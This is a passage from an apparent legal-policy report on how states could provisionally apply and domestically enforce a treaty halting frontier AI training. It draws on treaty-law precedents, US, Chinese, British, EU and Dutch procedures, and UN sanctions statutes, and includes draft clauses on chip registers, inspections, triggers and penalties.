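Other arms treaties have gone further. A clause in the Convention on Cluster Munitions, reprinted by the International Law Commission, lets a state apply the treaty's central ban provisionally, but only from the time it ratifies. The Arms Trade Treaty lets a state apply its main restrictions on weapons exports as soon as it signs. In 1996 the parties to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe applied parts of a new agreement for a fixed period, from 31 May to 15 December, while they finished approving it.

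The rule for cluster munitions suits a halt better, because a state's legislature has normally approved the ban by the time the state ratifies. A state that had ratified the halt treaty and passed its statute could accept the halt provisionally while the remaining countries finished ratifying. It would presumably do so only if its main rival had too.

### Constitutional objections

Some countries reject provisional application altogether. Costa Rica entered a reservation to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, saying that its constitution does not allow provisional application in any form. Colombia made a similar reservation, although its 1991 constitution permits provisional application of certain trade and economic agreements. Brazil also excluded Article 25 when it ratified the convention in 2009. Guatemala and Peru accept the article only as far as their constitutions allow.

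Several other countries allow provisional application within limits. Germany's government will not provisionally apply duties that would require new legislation. Swiss and Russian law both give the government six months to submit a provisionally applied treaty to parliament if the treaty needs parliamentary approval. In 2020 Russia's Constitutional Court held that the government could not have accepted the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause without ratification, but the Dutch courts still upheld the arbitration awards made against Russia under that clause. A government can therefore be bound abroad by a duty that its own constitutional court considers invalid.

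The United States accepts provisional application even though it has never ratified the Vienna Convention. In the usual American view, a president can agree to it for duties the executive can already carry out under the Constitution or existing statutes. The United States took part provisionally in the international regime for deep-sea mining from 1994 until 1998, when the permitted period ran out and the Senate had still not consented to the treaty. The United States and Russia have applied a maritime boundary agreement provisionally since 1990 because Russia's parliament never approved it.

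These duties were light compared with letting a foreign inspector into a private data centre, which a president could hardly promise without a statute. China's 1990 law on treaties does not mention provisional application, so drafters would need Beijing to confirm which body can authorise it. The countries that forbid provisional application matter less, since they host little frontier training and could join after ratifying.

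### What could start at signature

The dividing line for a halt treaty is mainly whether officials can do the work with powers they already have.

| Part of the treaty | Apply from signature? |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes |
| Work on tests and inspection methods | Yes |
| Chip declarations | Yes, using existing reporting powers or voluntary reports |
| Inspector access | Only at government sites and those of consenting companies |
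| Duty to halt | Only between states that have ratified and passed a statute |
| Criminal penalties | No |
| Seizure of chips | No |

The incident channel is the easiest part of the treaty to apply early, because it needs only staff, secure equipment and an agreed list of what to report. The United States and China already have a channel, and a treaty clause would add a duty to use it.

Chip declarations are harder, since private companies hold most of the information. Some governments may already be able to demand it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under a 1950 defence statute requiring companies to report large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Chip locations are also sensitive, and neither the United States nor China is likely to hand over its list without getting the other's at the same time.

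Inspectors could begin at sites that governments own or whose operators agree to visits. Other sites would go uninspected, but the inspectors would get practice and find problems with the procedures while the stakes were low. Companies might cooperate if visits before the statute passed could not lead to penalties.

Criminal penalties should wait for legislation. In most legal systems a minister's signature does not create a crime, and courts would probably throw out a prosecution based on one. Seizure is also hard to undo. If a government seized a company's chips under a provisional duty and left the treaty a week later, it would no longer have a reason to hold them, but the company's training run would already be ruined. The company would have a strong claim for compensation.

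### Months gained, and the way out

The benefit of starting early can be estimated from the earlier crisis figures.

| When the warning comes | Delay without provisional application | Delay with it |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty text exists | 11–13 months | 8–9 months |
| Treaty signed at least four months earlier | 8–10 months | 4–6 months |

In the first row, inspectors start looking for chips as soon as governments sign, while legislatures are still working on ratification and the statute. In the second, they have finished before the warning comes. With nine months' warning, a signed treaty would then stop training three to five months before the deadline, instead of close to it. With three months' warning, it would still be too late. The estimates also assume, optimistically, that voluntary visits and existing powers are enough to find nearly all the relevant chips.

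The main weakness of applying the treaty early is that a government can leave when the halt starts to look likely. Under the default rules, it could give notice and turn inspectors away the same day, while keeping everything it had learned about the other side's data centres.

A state that has only signed the treaty can refuse to halt, so provisional application gives up very little compared with signature alone. Its exit rule is a serious drawback only if governments treat provisional application as a replacement for ratification. If a state did leave suddenly, the other governments would know that something was wrong and would still have a recent record of where the chips had been.

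Drafters can make leaving slower. GATT and the Energy Charter Treaty both required sixty days' notice, and the Energy Charter Treaty's twenty-year clause is an extreme example of duties that outlast an exit. A long notice period would be harder for legislatures to accept, because ministers would be committing the country for years without a vote. Something like the following might be tolerable:

> From the thirtieth day after both the United States of America and the People's Republic of China have signed this Treaty, each signatory shall provisionally apply Articles [chip register], [inspection] and [incident channel]. A signatory whose existing law prevents it from applying any part of these Articles shall name that part and that law when it signs, and may rely on no other exception. A signatory may end provisional application on 90 days' notice, during which it shall not move or conceal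 registered chips. Provisional application shall end after three years unless the signatory renews it.

The second sentence is meant to prevent a repeat of the Yukos dispute by making governments list their legal obstacles at the start. Ninety days would give inspectors time to visit the largest sites once more before they left. The three-year limit is a response to GATT, since it would force each government to decide regularly whether it still intended to ratify. But a renewal date could fall just as evidence of danger was growing, and a reluctant government could then leave by doing nothing.

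## Making the treaty effective in domestic law

Ratification and provisional application bind governments to one another, but neither necessarily binds a company. If an official orders a developer to stop training, the developer's lawyers will ask which domestic law authorises the order. In most countries with frontier developers, the treaty alone would be a weak legal basis for the order.

### Monism, dualism and self-execution

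Lawyers sort legal systems by how treaties enter domestic law. In a monist system, a treaty in force is part of domestic law, usually once the government has published it. In a dualist system, a treaty has no effect on people and companies until the legislature passes a statute to implement it. The Netherlands is close to the monist model and the United Kingdom to the dualist one, while the United States, China and the European Union mix the two.

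Even in a monist system, only some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning that courts and officials can apply them without a further statute, and one treaty can contain both kinds. A ban on a named act may be self-executing, but a duty on each party to take appropriate measures against dangerous training usually is not, because someone must first decide what the measures are.

A treaty provision that is not self-executing still binds the government internationally. The United States may be in breach if Congress does not pass the statute needed to implement a treaty (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

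### Three ways for the United States to join

American lawyers use the word "treaty" only for an agreement that two-thirds of the senators present have approved, or 67 if all 100 attend. The Senate can attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify without accepting them. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties.

More than 90% of American international agreements are made another way. In a congressional-executive agreement, both chambers approve the text through ordinary legislation, as they did for the North American trade agreements of 1992 and 2018. This formally requires only simple majorities, but ending a Senate debate usually takes 60 votes unless Congress has set special rules.

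This route has a large advantage for a halt, because a single act can approve the agreement and give officials the power to enforce it. But its legal standing is uncertain. Mulligan notes that no court has held such agreements fully interchangeable with treaties, and that some scholars, including John Yoo, argue that arms control requires the Senate's two-thirds vote. Congress did approve the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missile launchers by joint resolution, which is a precedent for this route, but a company facing a shutdown would surely still argue that the agreement needed a two-thirds Senate vote.

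A president can also make a sole executive agreement, which relies only on the president's own constitutional powers, needs no vote and can take effect in a day. The Supreme Court has upheld these agreements mainly for settling Americans' financial claims against foreign governments, which is very different from closing a data centre. A sole executive agreement could set up an incident channel or pause training at government laboratories, but it would be a weak basis for an order to a private developer.

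### What American courts require

The US Constitution calls treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", which sounds monist, but the Supreme Court qualified this in 1829 in *Foster v. Neilson*. The case concerned land that Spain had granted before ceding its claims in the region to the United States. The treaty of cession provided that such grants "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that a treaty is equivalent to a statute when it "operates of itself", but that when the parties promise to do something, the legislature must carry out the promise before courts can apply it. He read the clause on grants as a promise that Congress would confirm them, so the claimants lost.

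Four years later the Court reversed its reading of the same clause after lawyers showed it the Spanish version, which confirmed the grants by force of the treaty itself. A halt treaty would presumably have equally authentic English and Chinese texts, and a mismatch between them could matter just as much.

The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate, and required American courts to review their convictions and sentences. One of them was José Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death. President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the ruling. The Texas courts refused, and the Supreme Court upheld their decision 6–3.

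Everyone agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally. But in the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions, and the majority read this as a promise of future political action, not an instruction to judges. The Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The majority thought this arrangement would make little sense if the decisions were already enforceable in American courts.

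Bush's order failed for a related reason. The president can use diplomacy and other lawful means to comply with a treaty, but only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. In the majority's view, the Senate had consented on the understanding that the treaty would have no automatic domestic effect, so the president was acting against the Senate's implied wishes. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach of the international ruling.

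Under a halt treaty, much as in this case, an international body would make a finding and governments would have to act on it. If the treaty's parties merely undertook to comply with the council's findings, a president who ordered a company to stop would be in the same position as Bush. The 2025 version of the conditional treaty, under which states must ensure that development pauses, would probably fail in the same way.

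The U.S. Supreme Court requires no set wording, but judges must be able to tell from a treaty's terms that the president and Senate wanted it to have domestic effect. Replacing "undertakes" with "shall" would not be enough, since the clause in *Foster* used "shall" and the Court still found it was not self-executing. The Court has also accepted that a treaty could make an international body's rulings enforceable at home. Wording addressed to judges seems to help. Mulligan cites a 2021 appeals court decision that found a treaty provision self-executing because it required national courts to enforce arbitration agreements.

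Some lawyers doubt that a treaty's wording can settle whether it is self-executing. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Medellín*, thought the presence or absence of language about self-execution proved nothing, and proposed weighing several factors case by case. The majority answered that senators need to know what they are voting for. Sloss (2012) argues that courts and scholars have wrongly treated self-execution as a question of treaty interpretation and misread *Foster* as the source of the modern doctrine. If he is right, careful drafting would give less protection than the majority's opinion suggests.

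### Crimes and spending

Even a perfectly worded treaty would not give American officials all the powers they need. Mulligan reports that lower courts have treated treaty provisions that create crimes, spend money or raise taxes as needing an act of Congress, although the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point.

A treaty alone would not let the US government pay an inspector or imprison an executive for an illegal training run. The Constitution lets the Treasury pay out funds only under an appropriation made by law, and it requires tax bills to start in the House, which has no vote on treaties. In 1925 a federal judge wrote that treaties requiring payments had been supreme law but "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". Courts have also held since 1812 that federal judges can punish only what Congress has made an offence.

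The House thus gets a vote in practice, and no court has settled whether it must use that vote to support the treaty. In 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House was obliged to fund a treaty with Britain, and James Madison disagreed. For a halt treaty, a president would have to win the support of two-thirds of the Senate and then persuade the House, which would have made no prior commitment.

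### Three years without industry inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how long the gap between a treaty and its implementing statute can last. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, its drafters put at least two years between the opening for signature and entry into force, partly to give states time to pass the necessary laws. The United States ratified the convention more than four years after it opened for signature, but still had not passed an implementing statute.

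| Date | Step | Months since ratification |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 1997 | United States ratifies | 0 |
| May 1997 | Senate passes an implementing bill | 1 |
| November 1997 | House passes it with sanctions attached | 7 |
| 23 June 1998 | President Clinton vetoes the combined bill | 14 |
| 21 October 1998 | Statute becomes law | 18 |
| June 1999 | Executive order tells agencies to write rules | 26 |
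| 30 December 1999 | Rules for companies take effect | 32 |
| May 2000 | First inspection of a private plant | 36 |

Few members of Congress were trying to block the chemical weapons implementing bill itself, but the House had attached it to a bill punishing foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles, which the administration feared would damage relations with Russia. The House passed the combined bill 392 to 22 and the Senate passed it 90 to 4, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia*. Clinton vetoed it, objecting to the sanctions and asking for the chemical weapons provisions as a separate bill, according to the White House's *Veto of H.R. 2709* (1998). Congress later passed those provisions as part of a large spending act.

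During those 18 months the government could open only its own sites to inspectors. *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998) counted 35 military or government-related facilities that received initial inspections in the first year, and inspectors were permanently monitoring three army sites. But officials could not make a private company report its chemicals or admit an inspector, so the American declaration of May 1997 left out commercial plants. The chemical industry had accepted these duties and was waiting for instructions, according to *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* in Issues in Science and Technology.

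According to Leklem, the breach also limited American efforts to use the treaty against Iran, which had filed no declaration, and to question India, whose declaration seemed incomplete. Several governments reportedly cited the American delay when others pressed them to ratify faster.

Problems continued after the statute was passed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* attributes much of the wait for rules to "bureaucratic wrangling between U.S. agencies." The OPCW had scheduled American industry inspections for 1999, and when these did not take place it moved some to other countries, which resented the extra visits. Once the rules were issued, the Commerce Department planned to host far fewer inspections than the OPCW wanted, citing a lack of money and staff. It also planned to host only one inspection team at a time.

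The act gave officials the means to deal with uncooperative companies, including search warrants and fines of up to $25,000 for each day a company obstructed an inspection. But Congress also used the act to narrow the treaty. It let the president refuse, on national security grounds, a short-notice "challenge" inspection requested by another party, although the convention does not allow a refusal. In a halt treaty, the same exception could let a government keep inspectors out of the data centres that matter most.

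Many other parties were slower still. By February 2006, almost nine years after the convention took effect, 86% of parties had named a national authority to run it, but only 35% had adopted all the laws and administrative measures it required, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006).

The earlier estimates for a crisis allowed one month for a statute. The chemical weapons statute took 18 months, even with a cooperative industry and little opposition in principle, though Congress faced no emergency. On that timetable, a nine-month warning would have run out before the vetoed bill reached the president. A determined Congress could move much faster, but agencies would still need to write rules and appoint staff. The advance statute discussed in the next section is meant to get that work done before the warning comes.

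### China

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress has about 170 members, usually meets every two months and decides by majority vote. It rarely resists what the leadership proposes, so how long ratification takes depends mainly on when the government is ready. China ratified the Paris Agreement 134 days after signing it but took more than four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

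China has not settled what effect a ratified treaty has in domestic law. The constitution does not give treaties a general status there. A 1986 civil statute gave them priority over conflicting Chinese law in civil cases with a foreign element, but the Civil Code that replaced it in 2021 left the rule out. The Supreme People's Court restored much of the practice for foreign-related civil and commercial cases in a 2023 interpretation. For trade disputes with the government, however, the court had told judges in 2002 to apply Chinese law rather than apply the World Trade Organization's agreements directly. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires the state to take appropriate measures to carry out treaties but leaves the method open.

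A halt treaty would not fit clearly into any of these categories, and under Chinese law only a statute can create a crime. But the Standing Committee can pass most statutes as well as ratify treaties, so it could ratify the treaty and pass the statute at the same meeting. China's government can also issue regulations before a treaty takes effect. It issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, sixteen months before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, while American companies did not get most of their rules until the end of 1999.

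Foreign governments will probably worry less about whether China has a statute than about whether its officials will use it. Chinese courts seldom constrain the leadership on matters of national security, so a published law would be weak evidence that a halt was under way. It would still be useful to other parties because it would name the responsible ministry and the penalties, and they could ask about both before activation.

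### The United Kingdom

In Britain, ministers negotiate and ratify treaties under powers inherited from the Crown. If treaties automatically changed domestic law, ministers could legislate without Parliament. British courts therefore do not enforce a treaty duty against a private person unless a statute has adopted it. Even if a halt treaty clearly banned training, a British company could continue until Parliament passed an act adopting the ban.

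Parliament has a separate and weaker role in ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must put most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, which takes five or six weeks when both houses are sitting and longer over a holiday. If neither house objects, ministers can ratify without a vote. The House of Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by objecting repeatedly, but an objection from the House of Lords only requires ministers to explain why they still want to ratify. In exceptional cases, ministers can skip the procedure.

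By convention, Britain passes any necessary statute before it ratifies a treaty. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Parliament passed the act in April 1996 and Britain ratified the following month. This order delays ratification, but it means officials already have their powers on the day the treaty binds Britain.

### The European Union

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU joins international agreements. The member states' governments, meeting in the Council, authorise the negotiations and later conclude the agreement. They usually decide by qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, but need unanimity in some areas, such as foreign and security policy. The European Parliament must consent to most agreements in areas where it shares the power to legislate.

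The process can take much longer if an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept. Each member state then also has to ratify this "mixed agreement" by its own procedure. The EU signed a mixed trade agreement with Canada in 2016, after the regional parliament of Wallonia in Belgium had delayed the signing. Nine years later, several national parliaments had still not approved it, though most of it has applied provisionally since 2017.

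A halt treaty might well be mixed, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems. A treaty limited to civilian models would therefore have a better chance of going through the EU's institutions alone. The EU can ratify a mixed agreement before all of its members do, as it did with the Paris Agreement, but its commitment then covers only the matters within its own powers.

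Agreements the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. The EU's Court of Justice lets people rely on a provision directly if it is clear, precise and not dependent on further measures. Even then, enforcing a halt would need more legislation. The AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a general-purpose model that a company has put on the market, but stopping the training of an unreleased model is a different power. Prison sentences would have to come from national law.

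### The Netherlands

The Dutch constitution goes furthest in letting treaties take effect without implementing legislation. Treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government publishes them, and courts must set aside any statute that conflicts with them. A treaty laid before both chambers of parliament is approved without a vote after 30 days unless either chamber, or a fifth of its members, asks for one.

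In 2014 the Dutch Supreme Court struck down an exemption from the national smoking ban for small bars without staff, because it conflicted with the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. A group campaigning for clean air had brought the case. The treaty requires parties to adopt effective measures against smoke in indoor public places. It left governments some choice of measures, but the court found the required result clear enough to apply. An American court following *Medellín* would probably have treated the same provision as a promise to legislate.

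The Netherlands hosts little frontier training, so this openness would not stop many large runs. The country matters to AI mainly because of ASML, which makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. A treaty ban on supplying a country that broke the halt could be enforceable in Dutch courts if it were worded precisely enough.

| Route | Votes needed | Usual time or recent example |
|---|---|---|
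| US treaty | Two-thirds of senators present, then both chambers for any statute | 10 months for New START; over 4 years for chemical weapons, plus 18 months for the statute |
| US congressional-executive agreement | Majority in both chambers, often with 60 senators to end debate | 14 months for the 2018 North American trade agreement |
| US sole executive agreement | None | Days, but a weak basis for orders to companies |
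| China | Majority of the Standing Committee | 4 months for Paris; over 4 years for chemical weapons |
| United Kingdom | None unless a house objects; both houses for the statute | 5–6 weeks for the treaty, plus the statute |
| EU alone | Usually a qualified majority of governments and the European Parliament's consent | 20 months for the Council of Europe's AI convention |
| EU with member states | As above, plus approval in every member state | Unfinished after 9 years for the Canada agreement |
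| Netherlands | None unless a chamber, or a fifth of its members, asks for a vote | From 30 days |

### A clause meant to work by itself

A drafter who wanted the halt to bind companies without further legislation might write:

> From the moment the Council notifies the Parties of a finding under Annex A, no person in the territory of a Party shall train an AI model using more computing power than Annex B allows. This prohibition binds all persons. The courts of each Party shall enforce this Article at the request of that Party's government, without further legislation.

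The clause bans an act directly instead of leaving governments to ban it, the distinction Marshall drew in *Foster*. Its second sentence resembles wording in the Dutch constitution. The last sentence states what judges must do and who may ask them to do it, since American courts generally presume that a treaty gives private parties no right to sue.

In the United States, the clause has a fair chance of taking effect in domestic law if the Senate does not change or qualify it. The government could ask a judge for an injunction, and a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court, which existing law punishes with fines and imprisonment. A partial precedent is a 1925 case in which the Supreme Court let the Attorney General sue to stop Chicago from drawing too much water from Lake Michigan. The Court held that the suit needed no specific statute, and relied partly on treaty obligations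 concerning the Great Lakes.

But the Senate can declare a treaty non-self-executing when it consents, as it did for a major human rights treaty in 1992, and courts respect such declarations. Many senators would probably insist on one for a clause that could shut down a leading industry. Even without such a declaration, officials would lack inspectors, a budget and search powers designed for data centres. The company would also argue that a foreign council cannot switch on duties for Americans, an objection covered later under constitutional limits.

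The clause by itself would have no legal effect on a British company. Parliament could save time by copying it into a schedule to an Act and giving it the force of law, as it has done with conventions on air travel. In China, judges would probably wait for a statute or for instructions from the Supreme People's Court, while regulators acted under their existing powers.

The clause is precise, but a company could argue in the EU that it depends on a further measure, the council's finding. European judges might also refuse to apply the clause directly if the US Senate declared it non-self-executing. The Court of Justice has refused to apply World Trade Organization rules directly, partly because the EU's main trading partners do not let their own courts do so. Dutch courts are the most likely to enforce the clause, although even there a criminal penalty would need a statute.

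The clause is worth including as a fallback, since it costs little and might support an injunction while a legislature was still debating. It cannot replace a statute in any of these systems. A more reliable way to avoid the American gap is to make the statute a condition of joining:

> A State shall attach to its instrument of ratification the text of the enacted law under which its officials can enforce Article [halt] against any person in its territory.

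The US Senate imposed a similar condition when it consented to the Genocide Convention in February 1986, requiring the president to wait for an implementing statute before ratifying. The statute became law in November 1988, and the United States ratified three weeks later. The delay of almost three years could be longer than the warning time for a halt treaty. Governments could reduce the harm from such a delay by applying the chip register and incident channel provisionally while legislatures worked on the statute.

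## Passing the halt statute in advance: the model of UN sanctions laws

A legislature can pass a statute whose operation depends on a later event or finding. Lawyers call this contingent legislation, and some of its most heavily used examples turn decisions of the UN Security Council into domestic duties. The UN Charter lets the Council order measures short of armed force, such as trade embargoes and asset freezes, and every member state has agreed to carry out its decisions. But the Council cannot give orders to private banks or shipping companies, so many governments, often in the 1940s, asked their legislatures for a standing power to carry out its future decisions. Officials carrying out a halt treaty would need a similar power.

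### How the sanctions laws work

The United States passed the UN Participation Act in December 1945, two months after the Charter took effect. Section 5, codified as *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, applies whenever the Council calls on the United States to impose sanctions. The president may then restrict or ban trade and communications with a foreign country without another vote in Congress. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The original act also required the president to report on the Council's enforcement decisions.

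How quickly this works depends on the president. The Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, during the genocide there, and President Clinton signed the American order on 26 May. It took effect at 11:59 that night and overrode existing contracts and export licences. It also authorised the Secretaries of State and Commerce to carry out later UN arms embargoes themselves. The United States acted more slowly against Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), whose white-minority government had declared independence. President Johnson issued his main orders 20 days after a Council decision in December 1966 and 61 days after a broader one in May 1968. A 61-day wait would use up two-thirds of a three-month warning.

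Congress can also undo what it has authorised. In 1971 it allowed imports of Rhodesian chromium that the UN Security Council had banned, and it did not restore the ban until March 1977.

Section 5 could not stop an American company's training run, because it covers only dealings with foreign countries and the people in them. A president could use it to cut off an American data centre's foreign customers or ban chip sales to a country that had broken a halt, but only if the Council ordered these measures. The United States and China can each veto such an order.

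Britain's United Nations Act 1946, barely a page long, lets ministers apply the Security Council's measures through an Order in Council, which the monarch formally approves and Parliament need not vote on. On 28 September 2001 the Security Council told all states to freeze terrorists' assets, and a British order was in force twelve days later. Ministers had almost unlimited choice over what to put in these orders, which is partly why the UK Supreme Court struck down two later ones in the Ahmed case.

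Under the UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, ministers make regulations for each UN sanctions programme, and the regulations must cover whoever is on the UN's list at the time. When a UN committee adds a name, British banks must freeze that person's assets without waiting for a minister to act. Under Australia's Charter of the United Nations Act 1945, the government likewise makes a regulation for each new kind of measure, but additions to the UN's lists of people and organisations subject to asset freezes then apply automatically. Switzerland made list changes automatic in March 2016. Before that, its economics ministry had to amend an annex for every new name.

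| What remains to be done after the UN decision | Examples | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Names added to existing lists in Switzerland, Australia and, under the 2018 act, the UK | None in law |
| An order by the president or ministers | US section 5; UK 1946 act | 9 days (Rwanda), 12 days (terrorists' assets), 20 and 61 days (Rhodesia) |
| A new regulation | New kinds of sanctions in the EU, Switzerland and Australia | About 4 weeks for EU measures against North Korea in 2016 |

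On 2 March 2016 the UN Security Council added names to its North Korea sanctions list and created new trade and transport restrictions. The EU added the names within days but took until the end of the month to adopt the restrictions, because officials had to write new rules. A halt should therefore work like the addition of a name. The statute would already define the forbidden training and the penalties, so the treaty council's finding would only need to activate them.

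### "Without delay"

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, checks how quickly countries act on UN listings. Two of its recommendations (FATF 2012, since updated) deal with asset freezes, one for terrorism and one for weapons proliferation. Countries must freeze assets "without delay", which ideally means within hours of the UN's decision. The presidential order on Rwanda would have missed that standard by more than a week, though it concerned arms rather than assets.

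According to Rietbroek, the recommendation on terrorist assets is one of six that FATF treats as essential in every country, and a country rated poorly on three or more of them can face a rigorous review. Angola promised improvements in October 2024, but a year later FATF (2025) still wanted it to demonstrate an effective process for applying these sanctions without delay.

Some governments have passed laws specifically to cover the delay between a UN listing and its effect in national law. While Britain was in the EU, it usually had to wait for the EU to add names listed by the UN to the European list. A 2017 act gave UN listings effect in Britain for up to 30 days in the meantime. A country that wanted its own minister or legislature to approve a halt could pass a similar law, under which a short halt would start automatically and lapse unless they confirmed it.

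A bank can search its accounts for a name in minutes, but a data-centre operator may have to work out which of its customers' jobs count as training. Automatic legal effect would therefore save less time for a halt than it does for an asset freeze, unless operators had identified those jobs beforehand.

### What the statute should cover

Section 5 still mentions telegraphs, but it also covers "other means of communication", so it can apply to newer technology. Frontier training is harder to define so loosely, because developers need to know exactly what they must stop. The statute could define it by the compute used in a run, the size of the cluster or the model's capabilities.

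Compute is the most common choice. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, covers systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). A 2025 bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. The Secretary of Energy could change that definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, according to CongressDocket. Requiring approval protects companies from sudden changes, but getting it could take as long as passing a new law. California's frontier AI law also starts at 10<sup>26</sup>, and includes the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Otherwise a developer could stay below the limit by stopping the first stage of training early and using more compute in later stages.

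Data-centre owners may not know how many operations a customer has run, but they know how many chips they have rented out. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, take about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations and almost ten months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A statute could require owners to report large clusters and developers to count operations.

A definition based on ability matches the danger more closely but is much harder to apply. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks in its definition of superintelligence. According to Stan, the bill they introduced defined it as systems that beat people at most tasks. Reason reports that the "precursor" traits mentioned earlier are any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including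 the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and a company could dispute the meaning of "greatly" for months.

Sanctions laws avoid many of these arguments by referring to a list that someone else keeps. A halt statute could likewise ban training above the limit in the treaty's annex "as amended from time to time", so that a new limit would apply at home as soon as the treaty council adopted it. The objection is that a body outside the country could then change what counts as a crime inside it. A more cautious statute would copy the limit in force when it passed, and let a minister adopt later changes within a fixed range. The minister's approval might delay a new limit by only a day or two, but a minister who disliked the new limit could leave the old one in place.

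### Who switches it on

Under Section 5, the president "may" act, so the United States can fail to meet its obligation if the president does nothing. A halt statute could keep this discretion, making an elected leader responsible for a very costly order and able to stop a mistaken one. It could instead let the treaty council's notice take effect directly, as UN listings do in Switzerland. That would be faster, but senators would be approving a shutdown without knowing who would be on the council that ordered it.

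A domestic technical agency could also certify that the trigger has been met. It would understand the evidence better than a president and might resist lobbying more easily, but it would have less authority if a large company defied it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) warns that proposals for AI kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified.

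A compromise is to make the halt start automatically and require the president to act in order to stop it:

> A finding of the Council under Annex A shall take effect in domestic law 24 hours after the Council notifies the Secretary. The Secretary shall publish the finding at once. The President may suspend the finding's effect only by sending Congress a signed statement of reasons, and the suspension shall end after ten days unless Congress extends it by law.

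Under this clause, officials could not prevent a halt by failing to decide. The president could still correct an obvious error, but would have to defend the correction in public and then win a vote.

A halt statute passed in advance would still not guarantee enforcement. In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban the video app TikTok from January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times. Congress could let state attorneys general enforce a halt as well, though they have less access to classified evidence and might disagree about what the finding required.

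### Duties, searches and penalties

Some duties need to start when the statute passes. Developers would have to report large runs, name an official contact who can stop those runs, and show that they can stop them. Data-centre owners would have to check who their large customers are. On activation, developers would stop covered runs, and owners would cut off customers who did not.

The statute also has to specify what happens to a half-trained model. If companies can save it, they lose less and have less reason to resist, but they can resume quickly if the halt collapses, and a thief could finish training the saved copy elsewhere. Requiring deletion would remove that risk but would make a false alarm extremely expensive. A reasonable compromise is to let companies save their work under seal, with inspectors checking that nobody has used it.

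UN sanctions include exemptions that let people on the lists access funds for basic expenses, as the Council of Europe's *Targeted Financial sanctions* notes. The equivalent under a halt would be permission to run existing models, store data and perhaps do some safety research. The research exemption would be the easiest to abuse, so companies should need approval for each research project.

Inspectors could get a warrant before each visit, or companies could accept regular inspections without a warrant as a condition of registering a large cluster. Warrants give companies more protection, but regular inspections suit a halt better because inspectors would already know the site. American courts, however, allow searches without a warrant only in certain closely regulated industries. A statute could provide for both and require a judge to rule on a warrant application within a day.

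Penalties need to be large compared with the value of a successful training run. Hawley's bill would set fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Over a six-month run, the minimum would total about $180 million, which a leading company might be willing to pay. Fixed amounts also go out of date. The maximum fine under section 5 was $10,000 until 2010. The EU's AI Act instead allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

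The Sanders-Casar bill goes much further, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and, for companies, what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Reason magazine objects that people could face criminal penalties for recklessness even if they did not intend to break the law. A halt statute could avoid this problem by making it a crime to continue training after receiving an order to stop. Prosecutors would then have little trouble proving intent, and engineers would not have to guess whether their work was illegal.

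### Money, courts and expiry

Inspectors need a budget before activation. A legislature could fund them from general taxes, which puts their funding at risk in every budget dispute, or charge companies a fee for each registered cluster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates. Fees are fairer to taxpayers but can make an agency reluctant to shut down the companies that fund it.

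Whether to compensate companies for a halt is a bigger question. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, 100,000 idle chips would cost $144 million a month. Companies could recover some of this by using the chips to run existing models. If the government paid part of the rest, companies would have less reason to hide training or fight the order in court, but the government would also hesitate before activating a halt.

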